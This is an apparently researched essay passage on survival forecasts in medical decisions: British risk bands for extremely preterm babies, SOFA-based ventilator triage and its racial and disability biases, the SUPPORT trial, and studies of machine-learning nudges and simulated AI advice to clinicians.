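*Between-hospital variation in treatment and outcomes in extremely preterm infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) covers nearly 5,000 babies at 24 US hospitals. Differences in how often hospitals gave active treatment explained 78% of the variation in survival between hospitals for babies born at 22 or 23 weeks. They explained 22% at 24 weeks and none at 25 and 26 weeks, when almost every baby received active treatment.

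A hospital's survival rate at 22 weeks therefore mostly reflects its treatment policy, although this doesn't mean that 78% of the untreated babies would have lived. A doctor at a hospital that never treats these babies can truthfully tell parents that none has ever survived there, but that is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The British Association of Perinatal Medicine's 2019 framework allowed doctors to consider treatment from 22 weeks. The number of babies born at 22 weeks who received treatment and reached a neonatal unit then tripled, and the number of survivors in England and Wales rose from 13 in 2018–19 to 39 in 2020–21. Since both numbers tripled, the newly treated babies seem to have survived at about the same rate as the few whom doctors had been willing to treat before.

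Survival at 22 weeks is higher in several other countries, according to figures that BAPM has compiled:

| Place and years of birth | Survivors among live births | Survivors among treated or admitted babies |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2020–21 | 12% | 21% of treated babies |
| United States, 2020–22 | 24% | 36% of treated babies |
| Sweden, 2017–19 | 39% | 46% of admitted babies |
| Japan, 2008–12 | 46% | 51% of admitted babies |

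Most of the survival gap between the United States and England and Wales comes from how treated babies fared, rather than how many were treated. The US figures imply that about two-thirds of babies born alive at 22 weeks received treatment, not much more than the 57% in England and Wales. The comparison favours the United States and Japan, because their figures cover only babies born in selected hospitals with intensive care units. The Swedish figures cover the whole country but are based on few births. A meta-analysis of 2,226 babies who received active treatment at 22 weeks, mostly in earlier years, put survival at 29%.

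### The British risk bands

BAPM replaced the 2019 framework in February 2026. It kept the core of the old version but states more firmly that babies with the worst prospects should receive comfort care. Doctors first estimate the chance that the baby will die or survive with severe impairment despite treatment. They start from gestational age and adjust for factors such as sex, growth, infection, steroids and the place of birth. The result puts the baby in one of three bands:

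| Band | Chance of death or severe impairment | Typical babies | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high risk | Over 90% | All before 22 weeks; at 22 weeks with unfavourable factors | Comfort care; don't offer treatment aimed at survival |
| High risk | 50–90% | At 22 or 23 weeks with favourable factors | Either, guided by the parents' wishes |
| Moderate risk | Under 50% | Most from 24 weeks | Treatment aimed at survival |

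The average treated baby's band follows from survival in England and Wales and the impairment rates that BAPM recommends giving to parents:

| Week of birth | Survival with treatment | Severe impairment among survivors | Death or severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21% | 1 in 3 | 86% |
| 23 | 42% | 1 in 4 | 68% |
| 24 | 69% | 1 in 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 78% | 1 in 9 | 30% |

The average treated baby at 22 weeks is therefore just inside the band where parents have a choice. Doctors probably chose to treat the babies with better prospects, so the average outlook for all babies born at 22 weeks may be worse.

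The absolute limit at 22 weeks is more precise than the estimates of gestational age it is applied to. An early scan gives gestational age to within five days in 95% of cases, and later scans are less accurate. Under this limit, doctors shouldn't offer treatment to a baby recorded as 21 weeks and 6 days, even though the baby could be 22 weeks and 3 days.

BAPM's limit for offering treatment, a 10% chance of a good outcome, is ten times the usual 1% futility threshold. Weeks of intensive care may harm a newborn more than a few more minutes of CPR would harm an unconscious adult. Under the threshold formula, that greater harm would justify a higher limit.

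### Counting severe impairment with death

The bands count survival with severe impairment the same as death. BAPM's definition of severe impairment includes an IQ below 55, blindness, profound hearing loss, and cerebral palsy severe enough that a child needs at least a walking aid. A blind adult could reasonably object to a rule that counts a life like hers as a treatment failure.

Counting severe impairment as well as death can affect who decides. Suppose a baby has a 14% chance of survival, and a third of such survivors have severe impairment. Based on survival alone, the parents would have a choice. But the chance of surviving without severe impairment is about 9%, which moves the baby into the band where doctors shouldn't offer treatment. The same is true of any baby with a 10% to 15% chance of survival, if the impairment rate is the same.

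At the 50% threshold, combining death and severe impairment has the opposite effect and gives parents more choice. Kwok and colleagues' 24-week boy has a 45% risk of death with steroids and the right hospital. Based on survival alone, doctors would recommend treatment. If one in five survivors has severe impairment, his risk of death or severe impairment is 56%, and his parents may choose comfort care.

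BAPM replies that doctors have to consider whether survival would be in the baby's interests, and that only the most severe disabilities bear on that. It therefore leaves milder disabilities out of the calculation, and it acknowledges that families differ about which outcomes are acceptable. Concern for the baby's interests is a good reason to give the worst outcomes some weight, but it doesn't justify giving them the same weight as death, and it is hard to see why blindness alone should make survival against a baby's interests. If severe impairment counted half as much as death, the baby with a 14% chance of survival would score 88%, and the parents would have a choice.

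The impairment figures are also weaker than the bands suggest. They come mainly from routine checks at age two, and count children who can't walk unaided, are blind or have uncorrectable hearing loss. They leave out low IQ, although BAPM's definition includes it. Only 20 of the children had been born at 22 weeks, so the figure of one in three for that week relies on studies from other countries. For 24 weeks, the framework gives one in five in one place and one in seven in another, but either figure puts the average baby in the moderate band.

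### Who decides, and when the baby contradicts the estimate

In the extremely high risk band, doctors may decline to treat even if the parents insist. BAPM wants them to explain why and to offer the parents a discussion with a second senior clinician. In the high risk band, the parents' wishes guide a joint decision. One of the framework's examples is a 450-gram boy at 24 weeks and 3 days, for whom either treatment or comfort care would be appropriate. His parents choose comfort care, and he dies in their care after about half an hour.

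Parents have less say in the moderate band. In another example, a woman who has had steroids is in labour at 23 weeks and 6 days with a well-grown girl. She fears severe disability and asks for comfort care. BAPM says the team should recommend treatment, explain that they could withdraw it later if complications developed, and tell her that she could still legally end the pregnancy until 24 weeks. She accepts treatment. If parents continue to refuse, BAPM suggests a second opinion and refers doctors to separate guidance on resolving conflict, but does not say that doctors may treat against the parents' wishes.

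A pregnant woman keeps authority over her own body in every band. If she refuses a transfer at 25 weeks, staff can't move her, even if her partner wants them to. After the birth they can move the baby, because the decision then depends on the baby's interests.

A baby's risk band can change within days. BAPM describes a woman who arrives at a small hospital at 22 weeks and 3 days without having had steroids. If she gave birth immediately, the baby would be at extremely high risk and doctors wouldn't offer treatment. She gets steroids and a transfer, and two days later the risk is high rather than extremely high, so the parents can choose treatment. If staff had withheld both because they assumed nobody would treat the baby, the risk would have stayed extremely high and doctors wouldn't have offered treatment. BAPM therefore advises giving steroids when a baby born within the next 48 hours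 would be at high or moderate risk and the parents want treatment.

If a baby is born in much better condition than expected after everyone has agreed on comfort care, staff should reconsider with the parents whether the pregnancy dates and the forecast were right, without delaying treatment that would be in the baby's interests. A heartbeat or breathing doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. If the baby is in much worse condition than expected, the most senior neonatal clinician present decides whether to continue treatment, and may stop even though the parents had chosen it. A high-risk baby who doesn't respond to a breathing tube and ventilation may move into the extremely high risk band.

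When labour is too fast for a proper discussion, or nobody knows the gestational age, BAPM generally favours starting treatment. Staff can switch to comfort care if the baby proves very immature or its heart rate stays very low despite ventilation.

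## Survival scores in pandemic triage plans

British doctors place a premature baby in a risk band according to that baby's own prospects. In a severe pandemic, a hospital may have too few ventilators for the patients who need them, and staff then have to compare patients with one another. A patient may go without a ventilator that would probably have saved them because another patient's chances look better. The survival threshold therefore rises when ventilators run short.

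Many triage plans ranked patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. A European working group developed it in 1994 to describe organ damage in patients with sepsis, and researchers only later used it to forecast death. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies for COVID-19 relied on the score.

Staff give each of six organ systems between 0 and 4 points, using the worst measurements from the previous 24 hours, so the total runs from 0 to 24. The right-hand column shows the scores for a hypothetical patient, a 60-year-old man with COVID-19 pneumonia whose kidneys have worked poorly for years.

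| Organ system | Main measurement | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood, relative to oxygen breathed in | 4 |
| Blood clotting | Platelet count | 0 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, a waste product in the blood | 0 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure | 0 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (eye opening, speech and movement) | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, another waste product | 3 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

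Three of his seven points come from a disease he had long before he caught COVID-19. Similarly, a woman whose disability affects her speech can get points for her Glasgow Coma Scale score even though nothing new has happened to her brain.

### New York's plan

One of the most influential plans is the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), written for an influenza pandemic. Other states had followed a 2007 draft. The plan's goal is to save the most lives, and a patient who survives the present illness counts as saved, even if another disease is likely to kill them within a few years.

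The plan has three steps. Doctors first look for conditions that would kill the patient almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. Patients with such a condition don't get a ventilator while supplies are short. Everyone else gets a colour code, which for adults depends on the SOFA score:

| Colour | SOFA score | Access to a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 or less | First priority |
| Yellow | 8 to 11 | Only if ventilators remain after all red patients have one |
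| Blue | 12 or more | None while ventilators are scarce |
| Green | Not relevant | Doesn't need one |

The hypothetical patient is in the red category, but a slight fall in his platelet count would add a point to his score and move him to yellow. Patients in the blue category get palliative care and other treatment, such as oxygen by other means, and staff reassess them if more ventilators arrive.

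In the third step, staff reassess patients after 48 hours on the ventilator, after 120 hours, and every 48 hours from then on. Patients are supposed to have improved each time. If a red patient is waiting, staff can take the ventilator from a blue patient who isn't improving, or from a yellow patient if no blue patient has one. They may not take a ventilator from one red patient to give it to another. These intervals may have suited influenza better than COVID-19. Many COVID-19 patients needed a ventilator for more than a week, so some who would eventually have recovered might have shown no improvement at 48 hours.

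A lottery settles ties, although a child may take priority over an adult with an equal chance of survival. The Task Force otherwise rejected age as a criterion because using it would discriminate against older people. It also rejected first-come, first-served allocation and any preference for health workers.

People who depend on a ventilator at home or in a nursing home keep it unless they go to an acute hospital, where staff rank them with everyone else. A man who has used a ventilator for ten years could therefore lose it by seeking hospital treatment for a chest infection. The Task Force chose this as a compromise, because applying the plan to all long-term users would have meant taking ventilators from stable people.

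The treating doctor examines the patient and supplies the data. A triage officer or committee then chooses the triage colour without any contact with the patient.

New York doesn't appear to have activated the plan. When asked about triage in 2020, the state health department cited Governor Andrew Cuomo's position that it should not be necessary, according to a press report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles. Hospitals began discussing common rules with each other, and the NYC Health Department recommended that they set up crisis care committees. Any doctors who had to ration ventilators did so without the Task Force's statewide procedure.

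### How well SOFA predicted death from COVID-19

Nobody tested the New York plan in a real shortage, so the evidence about SOFA comes from patients who received ordinary care. Among COVID-19 patients who needed a ventilator, the score was only slightly better than guessing at predicting who would die. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites an AUC of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.63) for scores recorded 48 hours before intubation. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* describes a study of 15,112 patients at 86 US centres, in which SOFA scores before intubation also predicted death poorly, and less well than age alone.

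This is probably because COVID-19 mostly affects the lungs. If nearly every candidate for a ventilator has badly damaged lungs and few points for other organs, their totals will be similar, and SOFA scores will be of little help in ranking them.

*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports much better results from one hospital. Among 320 patients with severe breathing difficulty, SOFA had an AUC of 0.883, and every patient who scored above 11 died. But doctors intubated only 111 of the 320. As with SCARS-1, easy comparisons may have raised the AUC, here between the sickest patients and those who could manage without a ventilator. A triage committee has to rank people who all need one. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, where every patient needed mechanical help with breathing, the first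 SOFA score had an AUC of 0.57.

Patients' average score during their stay did better, at 0.77, which gives some support to New York's repeated assessments. However, the average includes days when dying patients were already getting worse, and a committee doesn't have that information when it first allocates a ventilator.

The Task Force had argued that any measure of overall health already reflects age indirectly. The COVID-19 results suggest that SOFA reflects it poorly. Adding age would improve the forecast but would be legally risky. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires any hospital that uses age to prove that an exception to the ban on age discrimination covers that use (*Civil Rights and COVID-19*).

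### Equal risks and unequal scores

SOFA's calibration also differs by race. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive care patients in the United States and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with equivalent scores. A plan based on SOFA would have given Black patients a lower priority than their chances of survival justified.

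*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* reports the size of the error in two groups of patients on life support. The researchers developed a score that combines SOFA with age in one group and tested it in the other.

| Patients | Observed mortality | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, development set | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Black, development set | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
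| Hispanic, development set | 20.8% | 22.3% | 19.9% |
| White, test set | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black, test set | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic, test set | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

Even small differences like these matter for patients near a cut-off. Suppose that a plan refuses a ventilator to patients with a predicted risk of death above 50%, and that SOFA-based estimates of the odds of death are off by the same factor at every level of risk as in the development set. If a Black patient and a white patient both had a true risk of exactly 50%, their estimated risks would be about 54% and 46%, so only the white patient could get a ventilator. The committee would have applied the same rule to both, possibly without knowing either patient's race.

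*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found a similar pattern in two large US databases. African American patients often had lower mortality than white patients in the same SOFA category. The AUC was about the same for both groups, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would miss the difference.

Adding age to SOFA brought the predictions for Black patients slightly closer to what happened, so age may explain part of the gap. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found that, among COVID-19 patients in one health system, Black patients had 27% lower odds of death than white patients. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses, SOFA and several social factors. This result doesn't show that ranking patients by SOFA alone would be fair, because that ranking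 makes no such adjustment.

Black patients may also be more likely to score highly. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system, Black patients had higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more, but Hispanic patients did not.

Researchers have since revised the score. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that the new version's calibration was fairly similar across recorded racial groups. But race was missing for 14.3% of patients, and 14.1% of these patients died in intensive care, nearly double the overall rate and well above what SOFA-2 predicted. If many of them belonged to the same racial group, the score could be much less accurate for that group than it appears.

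### Exclusions based on disability

Some older plans excluded people by diagnosis. Alabama's 2010 criteria allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia", according to Bloomberg Law's *Alabama Takes Down Allegedly Discriminatory Ventilator Guidance* (2020). Disability advocates complained to HHS. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program* reports that this and similar complaints prompted federal guidance on 28 March 2020, which warned hospitals not to give disabled or older people the lowest priority.

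Alabama settled on 8 April, agreeing to state publicly that the criteria were not in effect, remove links to them and leave similar provisions out of future plans. HHS later resolved complaints against Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah after those states revised their plans. The Tennessee case covered both disability and age discrimination, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020).

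Alabama's exclusions differed from New York's, which apply only to patients who will die almost immediately whatever doctors do. Dementia may shorten a person's life, but it doesn't mean that ventilation will fail this week. Excluding someone for dementia seems to reflect a low value for B, the benefit of surviving, more than a low estimate of p, the chance of survival. The settlements dealt with open discrimination of this kind. A score that adds points for the effects of disability without mentioning disability is harder to challenge.

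England had its own dispute over the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill) and depends largely on how much help a person needs in daily life. On 20 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance, told hospitals to assess all adults with the scale on admission. A score of 5 or more was a reason to question whether intensive care was appropriate. A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability might need help with shopping, money and washing, and so get a high score even though she would probably survive. After protests and a threat of legal action, NICE amended the guideline within a week. It told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess them individually.

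Some people in England were given DNACPR orders without being scored at all. A blanket order covers a whole group, such as the residents of a care home, so nobody estimates each person's chances or asks what they want. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care in England, investigated at the government's request and reported in March 2021. Some care providers told it that people in their care had been subject to blanket orders. Providers also reported about 9,700 DNACPR orders made since the start of the pandemic, of which just over 500, or about 5%, had not been agreed with the person, a relative or a carer. Some of these may have been individual orders made without consultation, so the figure isn't a count of blanket orders.

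### The 2024 US disability rule

In 2024, HHS issued a wider rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. Section 84.56 of the rule, quoted in Blumberg's *The 504 Regulations Now Explicitly Prohibit Healthcare Discrimination Based on Disability*, bars providers from denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a patient's disability or a belief that the patient will burden others. According to Disability Scoop's *Feds Bar Disability Discrimination In Health Care* (2024), providers also may not act on judgements about the worth of a disabled person's life, and the rule covers life-sustaining care and crisis plans. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Update on Texas v Kennedy* (2025) lists ventilator allocation in a pandemic among the decisions covered.

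Doctors can still withhold futile treatment. AAHD (2024) reports that people who commented on the rule understood it to leave room for professional judgement. A plan can therefore probably still rank patients by their chance of surviving the present illness. The difficult cases are patients like the man with long-standing kidney disease, whose disability adds points that may exaggerate his risk. (A separate federal rule covers bias in decision-support tools.)

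The treatment provision remains in force as of October 2026. On 23 September, a federal court in Texas removed other parts of the rule, which had required providers to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs rather than segregate them in institutions. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) confirms that the order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule in place, and LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) doesn't list section 84.56 among the removed sections.

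The 17 states that brought the lawsuit in 2024 argued that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional, but they dropped that claim in April 2025, according to AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026). Enforcement is now a bigger worry than the text. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department switched sides and declined to defend the integration provisions. That doesn't show that HHS would ignore a complaint about ventilators, but disabled patients can't count on a response as quick as the one in Alabama.

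### Taking the decision away from the bedside doctor

The New York Task Force had good reasons for giving triage decisions to someone other than the treating doctor. A doctor who is supposed to do everything possible for her patient will find it hard to also decide whether to take away that patient's ventilator. A committee can compare everyone who needs a ventilator and apply the same criteria to each. It also prevents a senior or persuasive doctor from getting special treatment for a favourite patient. The Task Force considered leaving allocation to doctors' clinical judgement, but found that non-clinical and informal methods were often subjective or did not serve the aim of saving the most lives.

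The treating doctor, however, is most likely to notice that a score is wrong. She may know that a patient's kidney results have been the same for years, or that he has improved since the last blood test. The Task Force wants committees to consider all relevant clinical factors and treat each patient individually, so they don't have to follow the score automatically, but they can only consider the data they receive.

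The value of letting bedside doctors override a triage score depends on whether the exceptions they want would usually be right. The ambulance evidence is discouraging, since none of the 198 patients whom crews took to hospital despite a rule for stopping resuscitation survived. But doctors have much more room to improve on SOFA. If a score barely separates survivors from patients who die, applying it consistently saves few extra lives, and a lottery might do almost as well. Doctors could do better than either, but nobody has shown that they would, and some would bring prejudices about disability or race.

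A sensible compromise would be to let the treating doctor explain why a score is misleading and require the committee to respond before it decides. New York's appeals process is narrower. Patients or families can object to a procedural or technical mistake, such as the committee deciding to remove a ventilator without considering all the relevant criteria, so that it can be corrected before staff carry out the decision. They can't appeal simply because they think the score is wrong about this patient. The Task Force rejected a broader process because of the constraints of a pandemic, and delay could harm another patient waiting for the same ventilator.

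Hospitals would also periodically review all triage decisions to check that staff had followed the plan and to improve later decisions. Some plans go further, such as Greater El Monte Community Hospital's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021), which include a triage review committee and automatic review as well as appeals. Automatic review particularly helps patients who are unconscious and have no relatives to object.

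A later review can show that a committee broke the rules, but it will seldom show that the rules were wrong, because most patients refused a ventilator will die whether or not their scores were accurate. New York's lottery would provide better evidence about patients coded red, because it would assign ventilators at random and researchers could compare those who got one with those who didn't. It would provide no evidence about patients who scored 12 or more, since they would not be in the draw.

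## Trials of giving doctors survival estimates and AI advice

A doctor on an ordinary ward can ignore a survival estimate, unlike staff following a pandemic triage plan, who have to act on a patient's score. Even an accurate estimate may therefore change nothing, which is roughly what happened in SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments), a large American trial of the early 1990s.

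### The SUPPORT trial

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) describes 9,105 adults at five US teaching hospitals. Each had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and 47% died within six months.

In the first phase, the researchers observed the care of 4,301 patients for two years without trying to change it. When a patient wanted to avoid CPR, only 47% of doctors knew. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Of the patients who died, 38% spent at least ten days in intensive care. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

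The second phase was a trial with 4,804 new patients. The researchers randomly assigned doctors, by specialty group, to an intervention or to usual care. Doctors in the intervention group received three forecasts for each patient: the chance of being alive on each day up to six months, the likely outcome of CPR, and the chance of disability at two months. The survival forecasts came from a statistical model that Knaus, Harrell and colleagues had developed from the first-phase patients (*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, 1995). A specially trained nurse also met the patient, family, doctor and ward staff several times. The nurse asked what the patient wanted, explained the likely outcomes, encouraged staff to treat pain and helped everyone plan ahead.

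The trial had five target outcomes. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Intervention relative to usual care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Number or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient didn't want CPR | 1.22 (0.99 to 1.49) |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
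| Reported pain | 1.15 (1.00 to 1.33) |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 (0.99 to 1.12) |

Communication didn't improve either. In the intervention group 40% of patients discussed their CPR preferences with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group.

A small sample can't explain most of these results. The interval for do-not-resuscitate orders rules out a change of more than about 15%, and pain was, if anything, slightly worse with the intervention. The effect on doctors' knowledge of what their patients wanted is less clear, since the data are compatible with no effect or with a fairly large improvement. But if doctors did learn more, it didn't lead them to write more orders or write them sooner.

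*Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later* (GeriPal, 2010), by a doctor who began his research career on SUPPORT, puts the project's cost at $29 million and sums up the intervention's effect as "NADA".

### Why the forecasts changed so little

Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, collected 11 explanations that critics had offered for the intervention's failure, examined ten of them and judged each inadequate. Several members of the team had worked on the trial, so they knew it well but also had some reason to defend it. They assessed each explanation separately, but several that are inadequate alone could together explain the failure.

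One complaint was that hospitals never delivered the intervention as planned. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, answer that staff implemented it "vigorously and completely". This is fair for the survival forecasts, which reached the team on time in 83% of cases, but much less so for reports of patients' preferences. In the first week, 56% of patients had given no account of their own preferences, and the team received the account on time for only 39% of the others, or about 17% of all patients. Reports based on interviews with surrogates arrived on time more often, at 72%.

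Other critics said that the nurses were too polite or too easy to ignore. On average a nurse had 8.5 contacts with each patient and 11.7 with other staff, but only 3.5 with the doctors, whose behaviour the trial was trying to change. These figures are consistent with doctors ignoring the nurses, but don't prove it.

Doctors may also have learned little from the forecasts. According to a commentary published by CancerNetwork, SUPPORT doctors estimated the survival of cancer patients quite accurately on average, while the patients were too optimistic. Patients who acknowledged even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care. This suggests that forecasts might have more effect if patients received them, although people who accept bad news may already have been leaning towards comfort care.

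Many patients didn't want to discuss CPR with their doctors, however. *Dying patients may not want to discuss treatment* reports on 1,832 patients from the trial phase. Fewer than a quarter had discussed their CPR preferences with their doctors, and 58% of the rest, or at least four in ten of all the patients, didn't want to. Some of those who didn't want to told researchers that they would refuse life-prolonging treatment, which they might receive anyway because their doctors didn't know.

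A six-month forecast can also be accurate without giving a clear signal. *Findings from the SUPPORT Study*, a summary from the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, gives the example of heart failure. The typical patient who died of it had an even chance of living another six months on the day before death. A doctor who waited for a forecast of almost certain death would have waited too long for most of these patients.

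I think the most important gap in SUPPORT's design was that it gave doctors a probability without a threshold or a suggested action. A doctor who read "50%" on Monday and "45%" on Thursday had no particular reason to act on Thursday. The nurse could encourage a discussion, but nothing in the forecast indicated that it had to happen that day.

One explanation, which Lynn and colleagues left for a companion paper, is that improving individual decisions was the wrong aim. GeriPal points out that hospital palliative care programmes were practically unheard of at the time. A doctor who accepted a bleak forecast may have had no obvious alternative to carrying on as usual. Connors and colleagues concluded that better communication might not be enough and that "more proactive and forceful measures" might be needed.

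### Prompting doctors to talk to cancer patients

A later trial was somewhat more forceful. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) wanted cancer specialists to have more "serious illness conversations", which are structured discussions of what a patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them. The trial ran for 20 weeks in 2019 at nine clinics of the University of Pennsylvania's health system, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients.

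All the clinics began with usual care. Every four weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of the clinic groups switched to the new system, until all were using it. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers separate the effect of the new system from changes that would have happened anyway.

Each Thursday, the new system emailed clinicians the number of these conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days. A machine-learning model calculated the risks from health records, and the list excluded patients with a risk below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, the system texted the clinician to suggest a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out for that patient or someone had held one recently.

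| Appointments | Conversation recorded, usual care | Conversation recorded, new system |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 155 of 12,170 (1.3%) | 632 of 13,889 (4.6%) |
| High-risk patients | 77 of 2,125 (3.6%) | 304 of 1,999 (15.2%) |

After adjustment, the increase for high-risk patients was 11.6 percentage points. (The paper gives two confidence intervals for this figure. The one in its results table, 8.2 to 15.5, is more plausible than the one in its text, 8.2 to 12.5, because the estimate should lie near the middle.)

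Manz and colleagues say that they can't separate the effects of the three parts. But clinicians had already been receiving weekly emails that compared them with their peers for about a year, and under usual care they still held conversations at only 3.6% of high-risk appointments. The list and the text messages therefore probably accounted for most of the effect. The forecast also helped by selecting the patients to list. Manz and colleagues cite evidence that cancer doctors correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. Doctors can be accurate on average, as in SUPPORT, and still not know which of their patients are closest to death.

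The published description of the list mentions names, earlier conversations and an opt-out box, but no percentages. If clinicians didn't see the risk figures, the Pennsylvania system prompted them to act while showing them few numbers or none, nearly the opposite of SUPPORT, which gave doctors numbers but no prompt.

A prompt to talk also needs much less certainty than advice to stop treatment. Half of the high-risk patients had a predicted risk of death below about 36%, so most of them would probably live for more than six months. Such a forecast could not justify withdrawing a ventilator. For a conversation, however, the threshold formula supports a 10% cut-off if the benefit of one timely conversation outweighs the harm of nine premature ones.

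Conversations also became more common among patients whom the model had not marked as high-risk, rising from 0.8% to 2.8% of appointments. Because there were so many of these patients, they accounted for just over half of all conversations under the new system. Manz and colleagues suggest that the increase occurred because clinicians had got used to thinking about mortality.

Even with the prompts, clinicians recorded no conversation at about 85% of high-risk appointments. Recording a conversation also doesn't necessarily mean that care improved. The 2020 study measured only conversations, and the researchers called for further work on their longer-term effects. An earlier randomised trial, which relied mainly on training doctors to use the same conversation guide, reduced patients' anxiety and depression but didn't show that their treatment matched their goals any better. SUPPORT was a harder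 test to pass because it measured what happened to patients as well as what doctors discussed.

### Advice during simulated trauma care

Both of those trials gave doctors days or weeks to act. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested advice under time pressure, in the trauma resuscitation (emergency treatment) of badly injured children. Participants had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The children's hearts were still beating, and nobody had to decide whether to stop treatment.

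In an online experiment, 35 clinicians from six US health systems, most of them surgeons or other doctors still in training, each worked through 12 cases based on real ones. A voice described the ambulance crew's report and the examination for about a minute and a half, and the participant then had 30 seconds to finish answering. Three cases had no AI support, three had a display that collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, and six had the same display plus a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment, which appeared when the voice finished. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without a working AI, so that nine of the 12 were right and three were wrong. They warned participants only that the system could make mistakes.

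Participants were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone made no significant difference, but neither did adding recommendations to it. The results look different when split by the moment at which participants settled on their final answer:

| Support | Correct, if settled while the voice was speaking | Correct, if settled afterwards |
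|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The recommendations can't have caused the improvement in the middle column, because they hadn't appeared yet. Few people changed their minds after seeing them. Fifteen answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, and two changed from right to wrong after an incorrect one. The net gain was 13 in 408 decisions, or about three percentage points, compared with an overall difference between the groups of around ten. Chance or differences between the cases may account for some of the rest. I would therefore be cautious about treating the experiment as proof that recommendations work.

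The experiment is more informative about how people handle right and wrong advice. Correct recommendations appeared in time to be useful for 203 decisions, but 69 of those (34%) still ended in a wrong answer. Most of these participants had already chosen an answer. Of the 66 who had a wrong answer when correct advice appeared and either kept it or corrected it, 51 kept it. Incorrect recommendations appeared in time for 71 decisions, and 34 of those (48%) ended in the recommended wrong answer. In 26 of the 34, the participant had chosen that answer before seeing the recommendation, so the advice could have caused at most eight wrong answers, or 11% of the 71.

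Mastrianni and colleagues found no sign that AI support slowed participants down, partly because the recommendations came so late. In about a third of the decisions that should have had a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Earlier recommendations would reach more clinicians before they decided, but would be based on less information.

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and several valued being made to think again. Twelve ignored them, some because they didn't know how the system had been trained and others because they thought such decisions depend on values as well as data. Participants also worried that going against the system could make colleagues distrust them or get them into legal trouble, so doctors may feel unable to override a tool even when they have full authority to do so. One surgical resident, who assumed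 that the developers had trained the system on the best standards, wrote, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says."

### Taking part of the advice

Studies of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, show in more detail how doctors respond. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they often disagree about how much of each to give.

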